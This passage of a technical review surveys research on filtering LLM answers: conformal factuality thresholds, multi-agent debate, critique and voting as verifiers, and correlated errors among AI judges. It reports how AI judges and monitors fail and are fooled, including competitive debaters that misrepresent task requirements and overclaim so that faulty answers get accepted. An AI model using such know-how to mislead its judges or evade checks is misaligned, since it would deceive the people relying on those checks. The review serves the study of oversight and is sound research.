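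The guarantee is about whole answers. A 90% target means that at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim, which is usually much harder to achieve than 90% precision. The guarantee also comes with several conditions:

- **The same kind of questions.** The labelled and new questions must be exchangeable, roughly meaning that they come from the same mix and that their order carries no information.
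- **Correct labels.** If a model labels claims by whether a text supports them, the guarantee covers only the model's view of support.
- **An average.** The rate can be lower for a particular topic, or for an unlucky set of labelled answers. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers in half, the share of answers without false claims varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, though part of that comes from testing on only 25 answers.
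- **Empty answers count as correct.** A filter that removes everything meets any target.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 inputs from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves. Their best scoring method generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim. On short biographies, the share of answers without false claims rose from roughly 25% to 80%, while the filter removed about half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, the filter achieved a similar gain by removing only about a tenth of the claims.

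The number of judges who accept a claim could also serve as its score, but three judges can produce only four values. If more than 10% of the labelled answers contain a false claim that all three judges accepted, no threshold on the votes can reach a 90% target without dropping every claim. The filter would have to break ties at random or use a finer score to keep any claims.

### The price of the guarantee

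Later experiments removed far more. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied the method to answers by a model that decides for itself when to search for more evidence, again without debate. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Target | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Kept claims that are supported | Non-empty answers fully supported |
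|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 86.8% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 89.0% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 90.2% | 89.1% |

At the 95% target, 83% of the answers were empty and were counted as correct. Only 89.1% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, so a user who receives one can't assume it has a 95% chance of being correct.

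Raising the target from 80% to 95% removed about five-sixths of the remaining claims and improved precision by only 3.4 points. These figures imply that roughly 86% of the removed claims were supported, or about six supported claims for every unsupported one. The stricter target is therefore worthwhile only if accepting an unsupported claim does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a supported one.

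This was the worst of six combinations of model and dataset. Across the six, 17% to 60% of answers kept at least one claim at the 95% target, and the filter kept 11% to 43% of claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used a fixed search procedure and tested the same Llama model, but GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-6 Luna. Its filter kept only 4% to 31% of claims.

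Filtering discards true claims partly because few answers are labelled. Rehman and Yeh set each threshold with 30 questions. For a 95% target, the formula gives position 30, so the highest-scoring false claim determines the threshold. At 92.5%, the position is 29 and the filter can ignore that claim, which raised the share of non-empty answers from 17.2% to 35.8%. A 99% target would need at least 99 labelled questions, because with fewer the filter can guarantee that target only by returning empty answers.

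The scoring method is probably the larger problem. Rehman and Yeh score a claim by how closely it resembles a retrieved passage and how well that passage matched the search. A claim that the Zhuang population is 18 million closely resembles a passage that gives 19 million, so a false claim can easily score above many true ones. A threshold high enough to remove the false claim would also remove those true ones.

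Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that a small entailment model matched or beat larger language models at scoring claims in biographies, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

They also tested what happens when the labelled answers differ from the new ones. When they set the threshold using GPT-4's answers and applied it to another model's, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough such false claims to the labelled set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. A team that changes its model, claim splitter or subject should therefore label new answers and set the threshold again.

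### Neutral verdicts when the evidence is clear

A judge can also discard true claims by abstaining when it should give a verdict. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in DebateCV, its system for checking real-world claims. One debater always supports the claim and another always attacks it, using the same evidence. A moderator then chooses between "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence".

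A neutral verdict is sometimes right. For the claim that the premier of Victoria sold water rights to China, both debaters offered only inferences, and the moderator correctly found too little evidence to decide. But untrained moderators also gave neutral verdicts when the evidence settled the claim. The table shows results for 500 claims with evidence from an automatic search. Each error rate is the percentage of claims wrongly judged neutral, out of those whose correct label was not neutral.

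| System | Accuracy | Wrongly "not enough evidence" | Wrongly "conflicting evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 45.6% | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 53.4% | 9.4% | 26.2% |
| Debate, trained moderator | 72.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| One fine-tuned model | 70.2% | – | – |

The debate roughly doubled both error rates, and most of the wrong neutral verdicts were "conflicting evidence". He et al. suggest that the moderator avoids contradicting either debater. The format makes this more likely because one debater must attack every claim, so the moderator sees a case against even well-supported ones. A filter that requires positive evidence would discard all the true claims that received these neutral verdicts.

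To address this, He et al. trained the moderator on 3,068 claims with known verdicts. They first ran the debate on these claims with the untrained moderator, which ruled correctly on 2,148, and trained it to imitate those rulings. For the other 920, they gave another model the correct verdict and had it write a justification based on the debate. They then trained the moderator to prefer this version to its original ruling. Imitation alone raised accuracy to 67.2%, and adding the preference training raised it to 72.0%.

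Most of this gain doesn't depend on debate, since a single fine-tuned model reached 70.2%. Part of the remaining 1.8 points may come from the debaters running on GPT-4o-mini, while the moderator and the single model ran on Llama-3.1-8B.

The trained moderator also reached 65.0% accuracy without any evidence, up from 46.0% before training. It seems to have learned which verdicts are likely for this kind of claim, as well as how to weigh a debate. This leads it to give fewer neutral verdicts, but we can't tell from that drop whether it now accepts more false claims.

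### Facts that disappear without a ruling

True claims can disappear during discussion even when no judge rejects them. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 issues in the news. GPT-5 split the background of each case into facts and marked those whose omission could change the judgment. Human annotators agreed with these marks about 77% of the time.

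Each agent received some of the facts and an initial yes-or-no position. The agents then discussed the case for three rounds. After each round, a model checked which facts still appeared in what the agents wrote. There was no judge, so a fact disappeared only when the agents stopped mentioning it.

After three rounds, about 22% to just over 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's response, depending on the model, the type of case and which agents could read each other's messages. GPT-4.1 lost the most. On news issues, 67.8% of its critical facts disappeared when all the agents could read one another's messages, compared with 19.2% when they wrote three rounds without exchanging messages, so most of that loss came from the discussion rather than from repeated rewriting.

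The agents tended to keep general facts and drop specific details. GPT-5 judged that the facts still mentioned by at least one agent gave a misleading picture in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news issues. A precision score would not detect this problem, because those facts could all be true.

Wan and colleagues also ran discussions on less controversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The agents reached the wrong judgment in 19.2% of them. This figure probably overstates the harm of discussion, because the single model might also have misjudged some of these dilemmas on a second attempt.

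Mixing models helped somewhat. On news issues, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 still mentioned 59.8% of the critical facts at the end, compared with 35.7% for a group of three GPT versions. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreements but did little to preserve the critical facts.

A filter can avoid losing facts during the discussion by storing the list of claims separately and requiring a ruling on each one. Wan and colleagues propose a similar shared record of evidence, though they haven't tested it. Without such a list, measured recall doesn't account for facts lost in the discussion, just as it doesn't account for claims the splitter misses.

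## Does exchanging arguments filter better than a single critique or a vote?

Running a debate takes more computation than asking one judge, and the discussion can lose facts along the way. It is worth the cost only if a cheaper procedure can't do the same job. When a debate beats a single judge, the gain can come from four sources, and each needs its own comparison:

| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that isolates it |
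|---|---|
| More model calls | The same number of independent verdicts |
| An independent check of the claim | A judge with one critique against a judge without it |
| The exchange of arguments | The same agents with and without replies |
| The way the system combines verdicts | The same verdicts under another rule |

Most of the experiments described so far change several of these factors at once. The ablation on competition mathematics, for example, varied the roles and the acceptance rule but not the exchange.

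### One critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues come closest to separating the four. In their experiment, a strong model (the proposer) answers a problem. A critic running on the same model reads the answer and may agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The problems are 976 programming tasks with hidden tests and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the results concern whether answers are correct, not whether a text supports them.

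The judge rules under four conditions:

- **Answer alone:** The judge sees only the problem and the answer.
- **Consultancy:** The proposer also argues for its answer, and no critic replies.
- **One critique:** The judge sees the answer and the critic's opening assessment.
- **Full debate:** The proposer and the critic then argue for two more rounds.

The published error rates imply the following precision. The last column is for a hypothetical system with no judge that keeps every answer the critic endorses.

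| Proposer and critic / judge | Unfiltered | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Critic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61% | 71% | 68% | 76% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% | 80% | 81% | 90% | 89% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% | 83% | 82% | 81% | 83% | 79% |
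| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% | 82% | 80% | 83% | 79% | 81% |

The consultancy figures in the first and last rows are approximate, because those runs covered partly different answers.

Compared with consultancy, debate raised precision by roughly 8 to 11 points in the first three pairings and barely changed it in the other two. Elasky and colleagues' own measure, macro-F1, rose by 14.0 to 15.7 points in the first three pairings and changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points in the others. Chance could explain those last two changes, but the test could also have missed a real gain of up to 3 to 5 points in those pairings.

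The paper also reports that debate cut false positives by 7.3 to 10.0 points in the three successful pairings. Its appendix shows that these are percentages of all answers. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted fell much further, from about 49% to 22% with Gemini, 70% to 47% with Claude, and 61% to 33% with the larger Qwen models. False rejections also fell slightly, by at most 1.7% of all answers, so the judges became more accurate and not just stricter.

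Debate's gain over consultancy depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. When the researchers removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, consultancy improved and debate hardly changed, so the gain in macro-F1 shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. They consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate.

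A control experiment gave the Qwen judges a second consultant, with its own answer and arguments, to test whether debate won only because it used more computation. The second consultant made no significant difference for the larger pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one. More one-sided argument is therefore a poor substitute for a critic. But the judges didn't make several independent attempts at the verdict, so we still don't know whether repeated judging would work as well as a critique.

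Faulty labels can reverse the result. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the same group measured a false-positive rate of 90% with debate and 30% with the answer alone. They attribute the difference to faulty labels in the benchmark. One task, for example, asked for a series of dates with both ends included. For 1 to 10 January that gives ten dates, but the test required nine, so a judge that accepted a correct program was counted as wrong.

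### When does a critique help?

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when given only the answer. The critic was clearly better in the three successful pairings, slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing, and only 0.7 macro-F1 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing.

Whether debate helps depends on how much better the critic is than the judge, not on whether the proposer is better at checking answers than at producing them. Every proposer model was better at checking, including in the two pairings where debate failed.

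The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's statements instead of summarizing them. Two transcripts show the difference. In the first, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program also accepted 3 and 4. Without a critic, the Qwen judge traced the examples from the problem and judged the program correct. When a critic pointed out the minimum, the judge worked through a new test case and found the error.

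In the second transcript, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the correct output was 1. The critic named this input. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table showing a special rule for zero that the program didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus classify the judges' reasoning in a sample of transcripts. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts, but this fell to 16–31% when a critic was present. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The judges in the successful pairings did their own checking in at least 78% of cases under every condition. Nobody compared the classifications with human ones, but the drop for gpt-oss is probably too large to be explained by labelling errors.

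The researchers warn that five pairings are too few to establish a law, though they can support a hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show which condition matters more. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain the difference in results.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so the weaker judge had mostly adopted the critic's verdicts. A simpler option for anyone building a filter is to make the stronger model the judge. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model raised macro-F1 for the answer alone from 66.1 to 80.1, while debate stayed at about 84. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank to 3.3 points, or to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler prompt.

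A single critique still added about five points over the answer alone. But most of the original gain came from bringing in a better classifier. Doing so is most useful when the judge can't be replaced, such as when it is a person.

### Taking away the replies

Comparing a single critique with a full debate isolates the effect of the replies. In the three successful pairings, the two methods had statistically indistinguishable macro-F1 scores, and the judge gave the same verdict under both on 94% to 99% of the answers. On code, the larger Qwen pairing used about 31,000 tokens per problem with a single critique and 60,000 with a full debate. For Gemini, the estimated cost per puzzle was $0.13 with a single critique and $0.49 with a full debate.

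In the smaller Qwen pairing, the replies made the judge more lenient, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and only 28 acceptances into rejections. This matters for a filter, but macro-F1 stayed almost the same because false acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9% of all answers while false rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%. Precision dropped from about 83% to 79%. The change would be an improvement only for a team that considers a false rejection at least as bad as a false acceptance.

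### Discussion against a vote

When there is no judge, the natural alternative to debate is a majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion, which *When Debate Helps* uses as its starting point. Suppose two of five agents have the right answer, and the agents influence one another without any tendency to favour the truth. Some discussions will convert everyone to the right answer and others will eliminate it, but the expected share of correct agents stays at 40%. The share is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current one.

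Discussion can therefore beat voting reliably only if correct arguments persuade more often than wrong ones do. It also needs something to recover. *When Debate Helps* calls this recoverable headroom: the questions on which at least one agent has the right answer but the majority is wrong. The gain over a vote is:

gain = minority answers recovered + new correct answers found − correct majorities overturned

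Suppose a majority vote among agents gets 70 of 100 questions right. On another 12, a minority of agents has the right answer, and on the remaining 18 none does. If the agents then discuss their answers, and this corrects 6 of the 12 and 1 of the 18 but overturns 3 of the 70 correct majorities, the number of correct answers rises by 4, to 74.

The experiments used two small models on mathematics, science and other exam questions, so they test how well a system chooses an answer, not how well it filters claims. With Qwen3-4B, four debating agents averaged 74.8% correct across eight test sets, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 independent answers. With OLMo3-7B, the figures were 60.1% and 58.2%.

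Debate's lead over voting with Qwen is fragile. One set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%, accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the vote scored higher than debate with both models. The researchers repeated the debates with five random seeds, but only to compare ways of selecting the agents, so the lead over voting comes from single runs.

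A second test better isolates the effect of discussion. The researchers applied the same final procedure, a vote with a judge to break ties, after each round. It raised the accuracy of the initial answers only from 76.1% to 76.5%, but reached 78.3% after two rounds of discussion and 78.5% after three. About two points therefore came from what happened between rounds rather than from how the system combined the verdicts. However, the agents also had extra attempts at each question, and the test doesn't include agents that reconsider without seeing their peers' responses.

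The content of the arguments did have an effect. After the researchers removed every mention of the answer and matched the explanations for length, those from correct agents moved the models further towards the right answer than those from incorrect agents did. The martingale result assumes that there is no such tendency.

Discussion also eliminates some correct answers that a later filter could have selected. In one test of four Qwen agents on 300 questions, the majority was initially right on 72.3%, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%. After five rounds, the majority was right on 76.3%, a gain of 12 questions, but the share with at least one correct agent had fallen to 76.3%, a net loss of 23 questions. A system that filters after discussion should therefore keep the initial answers.

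### Agents that try to win, agree or help

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the agents' instructions explain the mixed results. Two models checked GPT-4's responses for mistakes under three kinds of debate. In the competitive version, each agent had to defend an assigned side before a judge. In the consensus version, the agents tried to agree. In the collaborative version, they added missing evidence, conceded correct points and supported their statements with exact quotations, which the system checked.

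The table shows results for one task, in which GPT-4 had to decide whether factual questions could be answered. GPT-4o-mini debated Llama 3.1 70B and also acted as the judge. The rates follow from the published F1 and F2 scores (F2 gives recall more weight than F1 does).

| Method | Faulty responses accepted | Rejected responses that were faulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 22% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 29% | 65% |
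| Vote | 25% | 64% |
| Competitive debate | 63% | 73% |
| Consensus debate | 15% | 65% |
| Collaborative debate | 10% | 65% |

Competitive debate accepted almost three times as many faulty responses as GPT-4o-mini alone, and it got worse with more rounds. In the transcripts, competing agents misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. Collaborative debate changed little with more rounds, though its agents, which sought consensus, tended to repeat each other.

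Collaborative debate did especially well on this task. When the same pair used it to check GPT-4's fact verification, they caught 94% of the mistakes, compared with 88% for GPT-4o-mini alone. But slightly more of their rejections were wrong, so part of that gain came from rejecting answers more readily. Over ten runs of all three tasks, collaborative debate had an average F2 of 83.5, compared with 82.1 for consensus debate and 81.0 for GPT-4o-mini alone. When GPT-4o-mini had a much weaker partner, the average fell to 79.4, lower than its score alone.

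The stronger pair's advantage doesn't seem to come from making more calls. Collaborative debate beat repeated sampling from either model when both methods used a similar number of tokens, and it beat repeated voting even when the vote used 28 calls. Some of the difference may come from the quotation check, which doesn't require a debate.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against competition. An agent that benefits from winning whether or not it is right may make the same arguments either way, so the judge learns nothing from them. This shows that competition can't guarantee an improvement. Their ranking of the three kinds of debate is less convincing, because their definitions assume the worst stable outcome for competitive debate and the best one for the other two.

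These results are compatible with the gains from Elasky and colleagues' critic, which could agree with a correct answer. In Chen and colleagues' competitive version, one agent always had to argue for the wrong side.

### Screening papers for 28 medical reviews

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) compared voting, debate and adjudication on a practical filtering task, screening abstracts for systematic reviews. A systematic review summarizes all the studies on a medical question, which first requires screening thousands of abstracts. The test covered 66,622 records from 28 reviews. On average, 5.8% of the records were relevant.

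Three inexpensive models from 2024 assessed whether each abstract met the review's criteria. For the vote, the system averaged their scores. For the debate, each model received the others' answers and reasons and could revise its own answer once. For adjudication, a stronger model either gave its own answer or weighted the three original ones. The system then ranked the abstracts, and the table shows how much reading the ranking would save a person who wants to find 95% of the relevant studies.

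| Method | Diagnostic reviews (8) | Treatment reviews (20) | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 53% | 48% | $13 |
| Vote | 68% | 61% | $111 |
| Debate, then vote | 58% | 59% | $526 |
| Adjudicator gives its own answer | 55% | 52% | $1,613 |
| Adjudicator weights the answers | 59% | 53% | $1,613 |

The votes before and after the debate use the same three models, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the exchange. Voting after the debate cost almost five times as much as voting before it and saved less reading. Akinseloyin and colleagues found that the models' rankings became more alike after the debate, which left the second vote with less variety to combine. The weakest model, Claude 3 Haiku, benefited most from seeing the others' answers, but the first vote already included those answers.

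One flaw in the comparison is that the vote's scores were based partly on the models' reasons, whereas the scores after the debate came mainly from the final answers, so some of the loss may come from cruder scoring. Results also varied widely between reviews. On another measure of ranking quality, two methods that used the adjudicator's weights scored slightly higher than the vote for the diagnostic reviews (0.345 and 0.352 against 0.341).

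### The case for several rounds

Rebuttals have a hard time helping on the programming problems and puzzles, because the judge can already see everything it needs. In earlier experiments that Elasky and colleagues review, debate helped when the judge couldn't see the source text and the debaters could quote from it. A second or third round could also help when the agents search for new evidence between rounds, as in *Tool-MAD*, since a single critique can use only the evidence available at the start.

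Some disputes also take several steps to settle. In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example, the judge can decide only because each reply halves the range in dispute. None of the experiments above required the agents to narrow a dispute this way, so they don't show whether current models could.

Replies can also expose a bad critique. On the programming tasks, critics wrongly objected to correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of all cases. In one such case, the critic missed a step while tracing the code, and the proposer pointed this out in its reply. The critic repeated its trace, but the judge now had a specific step to check. With only the opening critique, the judge would have had to find the mistake itself.

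Debate was originally proposed for training, where the benefits could be larger. Rewarding a critic only when its objection survives a reply gives it an incentive to avoid objections that are easy to refute, and gives the proposer an incentive to offer answers it can defend. Elasky and colleagues add that speeches with no effect on the verdict might still provide useful variety in the training data. They used existing models without training them on the debates, so their results can't show whether replies would have any of these effects.

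## Why do false claims get past judges that share a model and evidence?

A second judge helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose two judges each accept a false claim with probability *f*, and the filter keeps a claim only if both accept it. If their errors have a correlation of φ (phi, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones), a false claim gets past both with probability:

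f² + φ × f × (1 − f)

In the example of 100 claims, one judge accepts 30% of the false ones. Two independent judges would both accept only 9% of them. If the judges' errors are correlated at φ = 0.86, both accept about 27%, so the second judge rejects few of the false claims that the first accepted.

Correlation between the judges' errors affects precision just as much. A single judge with 90% recall reaches 87.5% precision. Requiring approval from a second, independent judge would raise precision to 95.5%, but with errors correlated at φ = 0.86, it rises only to 88.4%. This assumes that errors on true claims are as correlated as errors on false ones.

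Judges can make the same mistakes for two reasons. Copies of one model tend to misread a sentence in the same way, and judges with the same documents lack the same facts, as when their only source is an outdated yearbook.

### Three roles, one model

All three agents in Ji's panel run on GPT-5.5 Chat and see the same claim and documents. The skeptic looks for contradictions and unsupported details, while the advocate accepts paraphrases and direct inferences. The domain expert checks that the evidence covers every name, quantity and relation in the claim. The agents rule separately in the first round, then read one another's arguments and may change their verdicts in the second.

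The test used 1,950 examples from six benchmarks, with equal numbers of grounded and ungrounded claims in each. The table compares the panel with a single GPT-5 mini judge. The last two columns show how recall changed for each class, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Single judge | Panel | Difference | Grounded claims | Ungrounded claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia, subtle edits) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | +18.0 | −1.1 |
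| Composed (four claims joined) | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RAGTruth (answers from retrieved documents) | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact (science) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.7 |

Only the differences on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact are statistically reliable. On Composed, where all four parts must be supported, both systems rejected nearly everything. The panel accepted fewer than 4% of the grounded combinations, so its accuracy is close to chance.

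Because the single judge was a different model, these differences don't isolate the effect of the debate.

### New evidence or a moved threshold

Ji distinguishes two ways discussion could change a verdict. The agents might introduce new evidence, or an inference that nobody made in the first round. Or they might read the same evidence more strictly or leniently, which only moves the threshold for accepting a claim.

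Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The panel showed this pattern on RAGTruth, where it caught more ungrounded claims but rejected more grounded ones. The same happened on WiCE, where the losses were larger than the gains.

The other benchmarks fit this explanation less well. On VitaminC, the panel recognised many more grounded claims with almost no loss on ungrounded ones. On SciFact, it got worse at both classes, which a change of model can cause but moving a threshold can't.

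The better evidence comes from inside the panel, where the model stays the same. In the second round, the agents mostly repeated themselves and one another. Ji converted the arguments into vectors that represent their meaning and measured how far each second-round argument was from the first-round arguments. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means no new content, and 95% of the arguments were below about 0.35.

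This measure could miss a small but decisive detail. Replacing "18 million" with "19 million" hardly changes a sentence's vector but can change the verdict. The exchange also improved accuracy on WiCE, from 78.8% when agents couldn't see the full debate history to 83.6% when they could. That improvement could come from a detail that one agent had overlooked, or from a better threshold.

A prompt rewrite turned seven of the panel's abstentions into correct verdicts. It told the skeptic not to reject valid paraphrases and to rule "not grounded" instead of abstaining when support was missing. This changed the decision threshold without adding any evidence.

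### Errors that no prompt removed

The roles did not make the agents' errors independent. This table gives the correlation between each pair of roles, first over all six benchmarks together and then as a range across them:

| Pair | All benchmarks | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic and advocate | 0.52 | 0.29–0.98 |
| Skeptic and domain expert | 0.65 | 0.41–0.87 |
| Advocate and domain expert | 0.86 | 0.67–0.93 |

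The skeptic did add some variety to the judgments, especially on WiCE and SciFact. But a majority settles the verdict before the skeptic can use its veto, so the advocate and the domain expert can outvote it, and those two often make the same mistake.

The 0.86 in the opening calculation comes from this last pair. But Ji's φ combines false acceptances and false rejections, so the correlation on false claims alone could be higher or lower. The calculation illustrates the size of the problem but doesn't measure how many false claims passed this panel.

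Most of the panel's persistent errors were false rejections. Ji had a language model study the panel's failures and rewrite the roles' prompts, then tested the original and seven alternatives on 120 new claims. The panel got 49 of them wrong under every prompt. The best alternative correctly judged every claim that any of the others did, so combining the prompts would not have improved accuracy.

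Of those 49 claims, 40 were grounded claims that the panel rejected. Half of the 120 claims were grounded, so it rejected two-thirds of the grounded claims regardless of the prompt. At most nine of the persistent errors were ungrounded claims that it accepted. These errors would therefore reduce the recall of a filter built on this panel far more than its precision.

The 120 claims seem to have been unusually hard. The original panel got 53.3% of them right, compared with an average of about 74% across the six benchmarks, so persistent errors are probably less common elsewhere.

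The agents' stated confidence wouldn't have helped find the mistakes. When confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7, 62.9% of verdicts were correct. When it was 0.9 or higher, only about 58% were.

### When ten attempts agree

Another way to measure shared mistakes is to run one model many times on the same task and see how often the answers its runs agree on are wrong. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang et al., 2026) did this for 434 tasks in banking, law and consulting. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task ten times, without any debate, and the researchers compared the attempts on 1,692 claims that the tasks called for, such as a revenue figure or the reading of a clause.

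All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims and were wrong on 34% of them. At least one attempt was right on 74% of the other 775 claims, but the most common answer was right on only 47%. A vote would therefore have discarded a correct answer on about 27% of these 775 claims.

The 34% may overstate the share of false statements among those the attempts actually made. An attempt that didn't address a claim counted as answering "absent", so the figure seems to include requirements that all ten attempts overlooked. The figure also depends on grading by a language model, which used criteria written by experts.

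Zhang and colleagues built a verifier from the same model that had produced the answers. One part compares conflicting claims with the source files, and another looks for evidence against claims that all the attempts agree on. In their example, the task is to find a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts give 100 million dollars from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million dollars from the final one. The first part checks the version history and supports 120 million, whereas a majority vote would have chosen 100 million. The second part finds that the currency is euros, which a vote would also have missed because all three attempts gave dollars.

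The second part corrects some shared errors. With Claude Opus 4.8, adding it to the first part raised the average score over five benchmarks from 54.3 to 56.1, compared with 49.6 for a single attempt. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, it never refuted a claim that all ten attempts got right.

But many shared errors survived. In about 70% of these cases, the verifier had confirmed a correct intermediate result but missed an error in a later step. For example, a verifier might confirm the revenue figures for two years but miss that the growth rate calculated from them is labeled with the wrong years. The model that made the mistake also has to find it without any indication of where it is, and it tends to stop checking where the original attempts stopped.

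### Judges from different companies

An obvious remedy is to use different models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

To summarise how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics:

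effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × mean error correlation)

The nine judges had a mean correlation of 0.39, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Their average error therefore varies as much as the average error of about 2.2 independent judges would. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number of effective votes above about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, but that figure would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Ambiguous sentence pairs may account for part of this gap, but the judges had only 2.7 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

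Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company (about 0.44) than between models from different companies (0.39). The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.46, and weighting their votes by accuracy improved the panel by only 0.2 points.

The company that made the model mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel also outperformed each of its members, so a panel with only a few effective votes can still be better than a single judge.

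Newer and more accurate models don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
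|---|---|---|---|
| Ji, one model in three roles | 3 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli, seven companies | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The figures in the first row are derived from Ji's three pooled correlations. Small gaps between rows mean little because the tasks differ. Still, three models from different companies had almost as few effective votes as three copies of one model.

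The last row shows that weaker models make different mistakes, with a correlation of only about 0.07 between frontier and small models. But more effective votes didn't always produce better verdicts. On the 400 pairs, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time and the three frontier models 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the frontier models were less accurate, and the mixed panel outperformed them by 71.3% to 68.0%. Adding a weak judge is therefore worthwhile only if its new errors reduce accuracy less than the shared errors it exposes.

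Hossain and colleagues also tried changing the voting rule to correct for errors that judges share. One rule gave less weight to agreement between judges with correlated errors, and another counted a verdict's supporters from outside a group of judges known to fail together. Neither had higher precision than a plain majority vote on any of eight fact-checking datasets.

Studies of debates between different models mostly measure the accuracy of the final answer rather than filtering, and they disagree about whether mixing models helps. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) argues for mixing models because each may compensate for the others' weaknesses, and the literature review in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) lists mixing as the most consistent source of gains from debate. But *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams usually failed to beat the best single-model team.

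In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a team of five Llama-3.1-8B and five Ministral-3-8B agents lost 14.0 points of accuracy on hard exam questions when they debated, and 10.8 points when each agent revised its answer alone. These small models debated with little guidance, so stronger teams may do better. Still, different models can lose their initial variety once they see one another's answers.

### Separate sources

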